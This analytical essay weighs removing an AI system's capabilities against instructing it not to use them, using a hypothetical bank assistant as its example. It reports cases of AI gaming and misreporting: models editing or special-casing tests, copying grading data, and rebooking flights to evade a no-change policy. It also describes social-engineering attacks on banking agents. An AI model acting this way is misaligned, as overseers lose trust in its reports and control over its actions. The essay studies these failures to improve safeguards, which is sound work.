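# Lacking a Capability Versus Being Told Not to Use It as a Basis for AI Safety

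## A system that cannot and a system told not to

The makers of an AI system can keep it from doing something harmful by making it unable to, or by telling or training it not to. Most products combine the two. Many people hold that inability is the stronger guarantee, because nobody can talk a system into something it has no means of doing.

Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* that Trust Bank, DBS and OCBC are launching chatbots that let customers ask about their spending in ordinary language. Suppose another bank wants a similar assistant in its customer app and sets two absolute limits. The assistant must never give investment advice, and it must never send a customer's money to a stranger.

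Two teams propose designs. Build A is a small model trained on the bank's own support logs, which contain years of chats between customers and staff. The bank's software gives it no transfer function. Build B is a large general model of the kind people also use to write code or draft contracts. It has a transfer function because the bank wants customers to be able to pay their bills by asking. The bank's system prompt, which precedes every conversation, includes instructions not to give investment advice or send payments to strangers.

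Build A seems to offer near certainty that it won't make a payment. However much a caller pleads or lies, nothing the model writes can trigger one. Its safeguard against giving investment advice is weaker than it looks. The support logs contain little about shares, so the model has little of value to say about them, but nothing prevents it from recommending a fund.

Build B forbids each of the two acts with one line of instructions. Staff can read those lines and change them the same day, and the model understands language well enough to tell a question about a savings rate from a request for a stock tip. The instructions work only as long as the model follows them.

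In October 2026, several American banks restricted the access of AI agents that other companies had built and customers were sending into their accounts, rather than relying on the agents' own instructions to limit them. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside agents cannot move customer money, though authorised connectors may still read balances. Schwab was turning away Muse, Meta's personal agent, dozens of times a week.

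The banks' motives were mixed, so their decision to restrict AI agents is weak evidence about which kind of limit is safer. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that lenders had also warned regulators about agents moving idle deposits into better-paying products, which earns customers more at the bank's expense.

### What the two builds are made of

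Both builds are language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text one fragment at a time by calculating which fragment is likely to come next. The calculation runs through a network of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. Pretraining exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular task. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

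Build A was fine-tuned on the support logs to do its job. But it too was pretrained first, so its weights may hold much that did not come from the logs.

The procedure that adjusts the weights is an optimizer, which is anything that searches a set of options for the one that scores best on some measure. In training, the options are settings of the weights, and the measure is how close the model's output comes to a target. A finished model can also act as an optimizer when it searches possible plans for one that completes its task.

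Later training can also teach a model to decline certain requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists this among the defences against bad actors, but says the developer must also make the model resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards). A refusal trained this way is stored in the model's weights and is copied with them. Build B came with trained refusals on subjects such as weapons. It probably has none about investment advice, since its developer has other customers who want the model to give it.

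The bank therefore needs a system prompt for its own rules. A system prompt is text that a service's operator places before the user's first message, and the model processes it together with everything that follows. Some prompts in the literature closely resemble Build B's. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts alone to turn general models into 21 single-purpose assistants. One of these, "BankHelper", is told not to give financial advice or process transactions.

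Such prompts are harder to write than they look. The prompt for a retail bank's question-answering agent in *Banking Done Right* (2025) tells the model to refuse anything outside banking and finance, but also to answer general financial questions from common financial knowledge. The model must decide in each conversation where common knowledge ends and investment advice begins. A prompt for a fictional bank in *Aegis* (2026), a study of voice agents, tells the agent to follow rules and policies strictly and also never to refuse to help.

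A model by itself only writes text. To act, it needs software that detects requests written in an agreed form, known as tool calls, and runs the matching function. The *Aegis* prompt names one such function, which verifies a customer's identity using a phone number and a security answer. A successful check returns a token, which the prompt tells the model to include when it uses the other functions. If there is no function for transferring money, writing "transfer money" does not change the balance.

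An agent is a model that plans, calls tools, reads the results and continues until it reaches a goal. Build B is an agent, and build A currently is not. Build A's two inabilities therefore differ in kind, because one comes from what the model has learned and the other from what the bank has connected it to.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A system prompt offers even less protection because it isn't part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model underneath build B can write their own prompt. The bank can accept this because its customers can use only the bank's copy. The problem is much more serious for a developer who fears that a stranger will use the model to design a pathogen.

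### Three sources of harm

How the two builds compare depends on what goes wrong. Shah and colleagues sort AI risks partly by who the adversary is, if there is one, because the defences depend on it. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly (in a very broad sense of the word) causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, there is no adversary. Their fourth group, harms from interactions among many people and systems, has little bearing on a single bank assistant.

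Build A looks best when the concern is misuse. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested agents much like build B. Each agent had 17 tools, a simulated customer database and 698 internal policy documents, and it faced a caller, played by another model, who was trying to get something the policies forbid. Some of the attacks depend on the order of events. In one, the caller admits that the money in an account is somebody else's payroll and then asks for an ordinary transfer between two accounts with the same owner. The transfer would be acceptable without that admission, so the agent has to remember it when the request comes.

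Four agents resisted between 49% and 65% of 107 such attacks in a single run. The grading was strict, so an agent could fail by leaking a protected detail or giving a colleague the wrong reason for passing on the case, even if no money moved. The failure rate therefore overstates how often a thief would get paid. Build A's corresponding rate for payments is zero, and it needed no skill at spotting fraud to achieve this. It would do less well against a customer who spends twenty minutes trying to get it to name a fund.

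Another source of harm is specification gaming, in which a model follows the wording of its task but defeats the purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places it among the harms that arise despite good human intentions. Anthropic describes a clear case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), from a simulated airline help desk. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. When passengers asked for a change, the model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired date, reasoning that this was not a "modification". At other times it upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and then changed the flight.

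The passengers got what they wanted, so "harm" is a strong word here. The behaviour stopped once the policy explicitly ruled out every way of making a change, but the airline had to know about the workarounds, or at least suspect them, to write that rule.

The same thing could happen in build B. Suppose a customer's rent is due today, the landlord is new to the bank, and the prompt forbids transfers to strangers. If build B also has a function that adds a second holder to an account, it could use that function to give the landlord access to the money without making a transfer to a stranger. Build A has no such functions, and it is probably too weak a planner to find a way to combine them.

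Build A is literal in its own way, however, because fine-tuning rewarded it for resembling the support logs. If staff in those logs sometimes told customers which fund they liked, build A has learned to do that too, and nothing in its design forbids it.

A model can also break a rule by mistake, without anything searching for a gap in the rules. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde that received a plea on social media for a small donation. The agent misread the request and sent the stranger its entire holding of a joke cryptocurrency, worth $441,000. A prohibition is of limited use against such errors because it only works if the model recognises that it is about to break the rule, and a model that has misread an amount or an account number gives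 no sign of recognising this.

Errors are also common in routine work. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 bank support tasks with simulated customers who were not trying to cheat. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules call for cancelling it. The best agent completed 25.5% of tasks correctly. When models were given the necessary documents directly, the best score rose only to 39.7%.

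These scores come from models of late 2025, and later models probably do better, so the pattern in the scores matters more than how high they are. If every attempt had the same one-in-four chance of success, an agent would get a task right four times in a row about 0.4% of the time. The best rate Shi and colleagues found for four in a row was 13.4%, so the agents evidently succeeded consistently on some tasks and rarely on others.

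That is moderately good news for a bank, because testing can find failures that cluster. Shah and colleagues are hopeful about mistakes for a different reason. They argue that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can cut the risk drastically, and that it should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. But their first remedy for mistakes is to make the system more capable, which counts against build A. Build A has no transfer function, so it cannot repeat the Lobstar Wilde accident, but its small size does not prevent it from confidently telling a customer that a bond fund cannot lose money. Incompetent investment advice can still do damage, and a weak model may well give worse advice than a strong one that sometimes makes mistakes.

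So the ranking depends on the source of harm and on the act, and two questions remain open. The first is whether inability is really the stronger guarantee, or only looks that way when the forbidden act is a payment and the threat is a thief. The second is whether inability keeps its advantage when build A changes, as it is likely to. Customers will want to pay bills in the chat, and sooner or later somebody at the bank will propose giving build A a transfer function, or access to a stronger model for hard questions.

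## What it means for an AI system to be unable

If the bank later gives build A a transfer function without changing the model's weights, build A will in one sense be able to do exactly what it could do before, and in another sense be newly able to empty an account. Both are ordinary uses of "able", and it is easy to switch between them partway through an argument.

### Ability and opportunity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities with a standard example of two trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, while the other has neither and is miles from a court. Both have the general ability to serve, because they have learned how and distance from a court does not take that away. Only the player on the court has the specific ability, meaning that nothing prevents her from serving now.

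*On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) starts from J. L. Austin's observation that "he can" sometimes means he has the skill, sometimes only that he has the chance, and sometimes both. The second sense sounds odd but is common. For example, a British citizen can apply for a passport even if he couldn't fill in the form correctly. In the same sense, a model that has a transfer function but doesn't know how to call it would be able to make payments.

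Even a skill is relative to circumstances. Kittle imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. One needs a particular song, one needs heavy metal, one needs something classical, and one can use any music. An examiner who tested them in silence would wrongly conclude that none of them had the skill. People who test language models could make the same mistake, because a model's performance depends on how somebody prompts it, and therefore on the user's skill. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives this as a reason why it is particularly hard to ensure that a capability is absent.

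### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, worked out a vocabulary for AI systems that keeps skill and chance apart. Their word for the chance is affordances: the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings through which it can influence the world, such as internet access. (The word comes from the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who used it for what things offer to a creature, as a trail offers walking.)

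A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given some hypothetical set of affordances, even if it could never obtain those affordances from its current situation. A trained model in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, even though someone would have to load it before it could produce any text.

Contextual capabilities are what the system could do with the affordances it has in its current surroundings. A model may have the absolute capability to browse the web, but without an internet connection it lacks the contextual capability to do so.

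Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances that it could eventually make available to itself. The example that Sharkey and colleagues give is a model such as GPT-4 that cannot add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can open a calculator page and get the answer there, so six-digit addition is reachable although it is not contextual. (The arithmetic has dated, but the point has not.)

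The three sets sit inside one another:

$$\text{contextual} \subseteq \text{reachable} \subseteq \text{absolute}$$

Everything a system can do now is also reachable, because it requires no new affordances. Reachable capabilities are in turn absolute, because the affordances the system could obtain are among the hypothetical ones. The calculator page shows that the reachable set can be larger than the contextual set, and the model in cold storage shows that the absolute set can be larger than both. New affordances enlarge the contextual and reachable sets but not the absolute set, so a transfer function would change what build A can do now without changing its absolute capabilities.

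The set of absolute capabilities is enormous. A model that cannot add is still "absolutely capable" of addition, since a calculator is one of the hypothetical affordances. What counts as an absolute capability also depends on where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Sharkey and colleagues count the system prompt as part of the system, so a model with no hacking skill can acquire a new absolute capability when somebody pastes the manual for a hacking tool into its prompt. If the model found the same manual online, the manual would be an affordance, and the model would have had the absolute capability all along. Either description is acceptable, but an auditor has to use one consistently.

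A system's ability to do something is separate from its willingness, or propensity, which is its tendency to express one behaviour over another. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, usually politely refused requests for harmful content, but it was able to produce such content, as people showed by jailbreaking it.

### Four ways to limit a system

A capability is absent when the model's weights do not support the behaviour, so no prompt can bring it out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model has to acquire through explicit training. A model that lacks a capability in this sense may still be able to do the task with a tool. The model that needs a calculator page, for example, lacks addition in its weights but can add by using the page.

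A capability is suppressed when the weights still support the behaviour but training has made it rare, as with trained refusals. From outside, suppression and absence can look identical. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from tests of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. The model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. After further training to comply and to get better at biology, it scored above human experts on the same set. The retrained model still fell short of the experts on a different test, finding errors in laboratory protocols.

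So the zero reflected, at least in large part, suppression of a capability, while the shortfall on protocols looks more like a lack of one. The extra training added some skill as well as removing refusals, so the evidence doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

Withholding access leaves the weights unchanged but denies the model the affordances (tools, permissions or connections) it would need to use a capability it has. An instruction is a rule in text that changes neither the weights nor the tools. If it works, it does so by changing what the system tends to do. Suppression also changes what the system tends to do, but it does so by changing the weights.

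### Ulysses, his crew and a sailor under oath

The story of Ulysses and the Sirens is a good test of these divisions. As The Huffington Post's *Sirens in the Grocery Aisles* retells it, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors into shipwreck. He has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, and he orders them not to untie him, however much he pleads. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter of Jon Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound*, lists ways people bind themselves, including removing options, making them harder or slower to get, and keeping themselves from knowing that the options exist.

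Withholding access from an AI system is like tying Ulysses to the mast. He still knows how to steer and badly wants to once the song begins, but the ropes prevent him. The appeal of this safeguard is that nobody has to rely on his good intentions.

The ropes that tie Ulysses to the mast hold only as long as his crew obeys his order not to untie him. His inability therefore depends on other people following an instruction. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, steering for the rocks is outside Ulysses' contextual capabilities, and whether it is reachable depends on how persuasive he is. They describe a similar case in which a dangerous AI system's only link to the world is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If the system is capable enough, it may be able to persuade the researchers to give it internet access.

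The sailors with wax in their ears are harder to classify. They know how to steer, their hands are free, and they could turn the ship at any moment, but they can't hear the song that would make them want to. Sharkey and colleagues treat a filter on a model's inputs as a guardrail that limits the model's affordances, so the wax also counts as withheld access, though to the song rather than the helm. The fit is a little awkward, but it shows that an input filter protects only against the inputs it blocks. Sailors with wax in their ears can still wreck the ship by misjudging the current.

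A sailor who has only sworn not to steer for the Sirens can still hear everything and reach the helm, so his limit is an instruction. It would still be an instruction if he had kept every promise of his life, and his record comes from voyages without Sirens.

None of these men lacks the capability. A passenger who has never handled a helm would lack it, but even he could grab the helm in a panic and hit the rocks by accident.

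### The two builds again

Build B's limits on payments and investment advice are instructions, and its refusals on subjects such as weapons are suppression. Build A cannot make a payment because the bank has withheld access. Its weights may well be capable of the rest of the task, since a model with ordinary pretraining could probably write a correct transfer request if its prompt described the function. For investment advice, the only capability Build A might lack is sound judgement.

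Build A's strongest guarantee therefore comes from lacking the transfer function, not from being small. If the bank removed that function from build B, the large model would be just as unable to call it. The two builds might still differ in what they could access, because a more capable system is better at obtaining affordances that nobody meant to give it.

Build A's affordances include the customers it talks to, who can move money in the same app. If a customer asks where to send the rent and build A gives the wrong account number, the money may go to a stranger without the model calling any function. So build A can cause a customer's money to reach a stranger even though it cannot transfer money itself.

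### Why "even if it tried" is not enough

A common test of inability is whether the system would fail even if it tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin similarly propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This rightly prevents a refusal from counting as an inability.

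A model that cannot do a harmful task reliably may still be unsafe. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for a model's success rate on a task. Below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, the model as it stands effectively cannot do the task. Above the upper one, it does the task dependably. Between them, it sometimes succeeds. A safety claim requires the success rate on the harmful task to be below the lower threshold, but evidence that a model is "not good at" something usually shows only that the rate is below the upper one.

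A useful definition of inability has to refer to the outcome, however it comes about, rather than to what the system tries to do, because some dangers are mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a sense of ability in which anyone who rolls a six was able to roll a six, even with no control over the die. One trading agent gave away its whole holding of cryptocurrency by mistake, and it was able to do so in at least that sense.

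### The two guarantees written out

Let $X$ be the outcome to avoid and $M$ the system. Let $I(A)$ be all the inputs that could reach the system under a stated set of affordances $A$, where an input covers a whole conversation along with anything the tools return. Let $B$ be a budget for modification, in money, time or expertise. An inability claim then has this form:

$$\Pr(X \mid M', x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in I(A) \text{ and every version } M' \text{ of } M \text{ that } B \text{ can buy}$$

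Ideally $\varepsilon$ is zero, so that no input within the affordances and no modification within the budget yields the outcome. An instruction claim is about an average. If $D$ is the distribution of inputs that the operator expects, the claim is that the outcome is rare on those inputs:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}(X \mid M, x) \le r$$

The inability claim implies the instruction claim for the same affordances. Leaving the system unmodified requires no resources, so $M$ is one of the versions the inability claim covers, and an average of numbers that are all at most $\varepsilon$ is also at most $\varepsilon$.

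The reverse does not hold. Suppose exactly one of a million possible messages makes build B pay a stranger, and customers are equally likely to send any of them. The instruction claim is true with $r$ at one in a million, but a thief who discovers the message succeeds every time he sends it. For the same reason, a figure for $r$ means little without $D$. The agents that did badly against FraudBench's attacks might break the same rules in only a tiny share of ordinary conversations.

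An inability claim has blanks of its own, and "the model cannot do it" leaves them all empty. Here is one sentence, "build A cannot cause a customer's money to reach a stranger", with the blanks filled in differently:

| Affordances | Budget for modification | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| A chat window, with no person acting on the replies | None | Yes |
| A chat window and a customer who acts on the replies | None | No, since one wrong account number is enough |
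| A chat window and a transfer function | None | Uncertain, since it depends on whether the model can call the function |
| A chat window and a transfer function | A week of fine-tuning on example transfers | Almost certainly not |
| A chat window, with no person acting on the replies | An afternoon of a bank engineer's time | No, since the engineer can add the function |

The weights are identical in every row except the fourth.

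Wallace and colleagues specify nearly every condition of their test. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They gave the model a web browser for biology and a coding environment for cybersecurity. Overall, the modified gpt-oss still performed below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The result does not show what an attacker with ten times the money could achieve. The team also did not try everything the budget could buy, since it relied mainly on one method, further reinforcement learning (training by reward).

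No finite set of tests could cover every input. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, watching a system's behaviour can show that it has a capability but can never conclusively show that it lacks one. In practice, people settle for statistical evidence. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) suggests, as an example, 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task in a test suite. If the attempts are independent, that takes about 4,600 failures in a row per task. This is still a claim about a rate, like the claim that a model will obey an instruction not to use a capability, except that here the tester is trying as hard as possible to make the model succeed.

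Dassanayake and colleagues also use "inability" more narrowly than the formula above, to mean that a model could not do the harm even if it were motivated and nothing else stood in its way. They classify external safeguards separately as control. They would probably count build A's missing transfer function as control, so two people can disagree about whether build A is "unable" even if they agree on every fact about it.

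The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, bases two testing requirements on how a model could be used or misused outside the laboratory. Signatories' efforts to bring out a model's abilities must at least match what the relevant misusers could manage, and the tools in the test must match the expected use, including uses that are only planned or under consideration. The code does not apply to a bank's chat assistant, but if it did, a bank whose assistant had no function for transferring money would have to test it with one as soon as somebody seriously proposed adding it.

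## The argument that inability is the stronger guarantee

An inability claim promises more than an instruction claim, but a bigger promise can also be more likely to be false, so the definitions alone don't tell a bank which limit to rely on. The usual argument for inability turns on what happens when somebody, or the system itself, looks for a way past the limit. It has four premises:

1. An instruction leaves the capability in place.
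2. Some input, incentive or modification would make the system use the capability despite the instruction.
3. An adversary or an optimizer is searching for that input, incentive or modification.
4. Where the capability is absent, the search finds nothing.

If all four hold, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get a model to disobey an instruction, but not to do something it can't do. A thief can try one story after another on build B until the model accepts one and pays him. The same stories won't work on build A, which can't make payments.

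The argument supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because it gives no estimate of how long the search takes. A bank might accept a rule that would take a thief ten years to get around. The argument also assumes that the capability is absent. A mistaken belief in an inability gives no protection and may do harm, because people stop monitoring for a capability they think is absent.

### The precedent in chemical engineering

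Safety engineers reached a similar ranking in the 1970s. In 1974 a cloud of vapour exploded at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. The engineer Trevor Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the process converted only a little of its raw material on each pass, so the plant kept large quantities of hot, flammable liquid circulating under pressure. Ten years later a toxic chemical escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India. Companies found it convenient, but not necessary, to store intermediate products like this one, and many cut their stocks drastically after the disaster.

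Kletz put the lesson into the title of a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". *Inherently Safer Design*, by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), describes how engineers now classify safety measures. Inherent measures remove the hazard or greatly reduce it. Passive measures contain it without any device operating. Active measures, such as sprinklers, have to work at the right moment. Procedural measures are rules and training. AIChE considers inherent and passive measures the most robust, although a plant needs all four types.

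Kletz illustrates the difference with fire. A water spray is active, because someone or something has to turn it on. Insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherently safer choice is a material that doesn't burn.

By this standard, build A's missing transfer function is closer to insulation than to a fireproof material, since an engineer can add the function in an afternoon. A model that had never acquired the relevant skill would be closer to the fireproof material, though further training might still teach it that skill.

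Workplace safety has a similar order of preference, called the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks eliminating a hazard, substituting something safer and engineering a barrier above administrative rules and protective equipment. It prefers the first three because they need little human interaction; a guard rail, for example, still works when workers are tired.

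Some writers on AI have adopted this ranking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the version in an international standard, which starts with inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, and finally "information for use", such as warnings. A system prompt closely resembles information for use, except that the model that has to follow it is itself the hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI research pays too little attention to designs in which the hazard does not exist. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases, also puts elimination first but accepts that it may not always be possible for the most advanced systems.

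The precedent supports only part of the argument. Engineers distrust procedures because people forget or skip them, which is a good reason to expect that rules will sometimes fail. But the argument also assumes that something is searching for a way around the rule, and this premise needs its own evidence because the solvent in a chemical plant does no such searching. If the premise is true, an AI system's rules are more likely to fail than a chemical plant's.

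The engineers also qualify their own ranking. AIChE points out that the dangerous property is often the useful one. Petrol has to burn to be useful, and a bank's assistant similarly has to be able to move money if it is to pay bills. Removing one hazard can also introduce another or make the process work less well. Kletz describes a helium purifier in which replacing carbon with silica gel rules out an explosion but makes purification less efficient. He says inherently safer designs are "not a recipe for absolute and complete safety".

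### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, did much to develop the argument that AI systems search for ways round rules. He describes the problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. If programmers add a penalty to exclude the action a system ranks highest, the system may next choose the most similar action that the penalty doesn't cover, because whatever made the first action attractive probably makes similar ones attractive too.

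His example is an imaginary AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It then considers cocaine, and then inventing a drug that isn't on their list. When they penalise forcing any drug on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to do so, and then to advertise heroin for voluntary use. After one more penalty, it goes back to telling jokes and helping with the rubbish. All seems well until it is too capable for anyone to edit and notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

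Each penalty in this story is sensible and rules out what it describes, but the goal stays the same while the number of ways to reach it grows.

Yudkowsky expects this only when three conditions hold. The system must be searching for actions that meet some criterion, and the domain must be too rich for people to list every relevant alternative. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and be certain that none of them is equivalent to it. There must also be no exact way to write down what people want. Chess programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't have to keep patching the program's definition of a win.

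*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that the richness of the domain matters. In automatically graded tests of AI agents, one model tried to get full marks without doing the task, and another repaired the grader after each success, until the attacker failed or the budget ran out. On KernelBench, where all the tasks in the experiment share one grading procedure, a stronger model's success rate at cheating fell from 76% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, where the tasks vary widely, it fell only from 39% to 17%.

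The zero shows only that those attackers found nothing. The researchers had also told the models to cheat, so the figures measure what a determined search finds, not how often an agent would start searching on its own.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky on the same page that a system which maximises some goal minus a list of penalties "looks totally doomed", so he doubted that sensible people would build one. He was at least partly right, since developers don't write today's language models as a formula with penalties attached. But people do give them a goal and a list of prohibitions in text, as in build B's prompt. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model then behaves like Yudkowsky's imaginary AI.

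### A support agent with four options

To compare a rule with an inability, suppose a customer support agent always takes the action that earns the most points. It earns 10 for a refund that nobody asked for, 9 for a voucher, 8 for marking the ticket as solved when it isn't, and 6 for solving the problem, which takes longer.

| Limit on the agent | Refund | Voucher | False closure | Solving the problem | What the agent does |
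|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | Refund |
| Rule against refunds, with a penalty of 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6 | Voucher |
| No refund function | – | 9 | 8 | 6 | Voucher |
| Same rule, but a refund now earns 13 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | Refund |
| No refund function, and a refund would earn 13 | – | 9 | 8 | 6 | Voucher |
| No power to close tickets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Solving the problem |

The agent will issue a voucher instead whether it is forbidden to give a refund or has no refund function. As long as it has a good substitute for the refund, neither limit works better than the other.

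The penalty and the deletion have different results when a refund becomes more valuable. At 13 points, a refund is still worth 10 after the penalty, which beats the voucher's 9, so the agent breaks the rule. The deletion prevents refunds whatever they are worth. In general, a penalty works only while it is larger than the gap in value between the forbidden act and the best remaining option, and here that gap has grown from 1 to 4, which exceeds the 3-point penalty.

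A penalty of 1,000 would have been enough in both cases, and a model behaves as though the penalty were that large if it treats its rules as absolute. But the rule applies only if the model recognises the payment as a refund. If the model can describe it as a goodwill credit, the size of the penalty does not matter. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar when it cancelled and rebooked flights that it was not allowed to modify. Deleting the function has the same kind of weakness, because another function may have the same effect.

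Neither limit has made the agent solve the problem. If the company deletes vouchers next, the agent will falsely close tickets. A third deletion leaves the honest solution, but only because this invented example has four options. Removing capabilities one at a time is therefore still a blocklist, which forbids the listed actions and permits everything else.

In the last row of the table, the company instead takes away the agent's power to close tickets. Suppose the agent gets points only when a ticket closes, and separate software closes it after confirming that the fault is gone. Refunds, vouchers and false reports then earn no points, because all three depended on the agent being able to declare its own work finished. Yudkowsky similarly wants AI systems to work within an allowlist of permitted strategies, rather than choose from every conceivable strategy except those somebody has thought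 to forbid.

The closest real experiment is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which gave coding models a written specification and tests altered to contradict it, so that a model could pass only by cheating. The models had instructions not to modify the tests, but some did so anyway. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that redefined what it means for two values to be equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wide range of tricks, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests. So an agent may find the nearest unblocked strategy, but it may also simply disobey.

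Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them but left other ways to cheat, just as an agent that can't issue refunds may still be able to issue vouchers. Hiding the tests completely reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on the unaltered tasks.

One result from this experiment counts against ranking inability above instruction. On the simpler of two sets of tasks, a prompt telling the models to stop and report flawed tests, and not to write code just to pass them, cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. This instruction covered every kind of cheating, while the read-only setting covered only one. A broad rule can evidently work better than a narrow inability. The effect was much smaller on the harder tasks, where GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with the same prompt.

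Other experiments removed something that several forms of cheating had in common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents tasks that they could do honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one run, o3 found a folder of grading data and copied the answers from it. When the folder was removed, the same agent did the task properly. Such restrictions cut the cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. Thaman's agents could succeed honestly, as the support agent can, whereas *ImpossibleBench* deliberately gave its models no honest way to succeed, which may explain some of the difference in how well the restrictions worked.

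Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moved the grader into a separate workspace that the agent could not touch. When told to cheat on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70% of the time before the separation, 30% after it, and 12% after repeated repairs. When the model could read the grader's code, it still succeeded 63% of the time after the separation and repairs. Separation blocked a whole class of cheats at once, but the grader still had to take in the agent's work, which could be fraudulent.

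### A thousand attempts

The support agent breaks its rule because breaking it pays. Rules also fail with no incentive at all, simply because a system has many opportunities to get something wrong. Suppose a rule fails independently once in 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

Suppose a company believes its system cannot do the harmful thing, there is a 5% chance the company is wrong, and a system with the hidden ability would use it on the first attempt. The chance of at least one failure is then 5%, whether there is one attempt or a million.

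| Attempts | Rule fails at least once | Supposed inability fails at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 51 | 4.97% | 5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 5% |

The rule is the safer of the two up to 51 attempts. A busy bank's assistant would pass that number in minutes.

Software engineers worked out this kind of reasoning for aircraft and nuclear plants. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider software that may be completely free of dangerous faults. Adapted to an inability, let $q$ be the chance that the hidden ability exists and $f$ the chance that the system uses it on any one attempt if it does. The chance of at least one failure is

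$$q\left[1 - (1 - f)^n\right]$$

which can never exceed $q$, however large $n$ becomes. The table assumes that $f$ is 1, which is the worst case for the inability. If $f$ is below 2%, the inability is safer from the very first attempt, since 5% of 2% is one in 1,000.

Such a ceiling is valuable for any system that will run for a long time. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that must, with 90% confidence, handle 10,000 independent demands without failing. Showing that it fails on at most one in 100,000 demands would provide that confidence. A 90% chance that the system has no faults provides at least as much.

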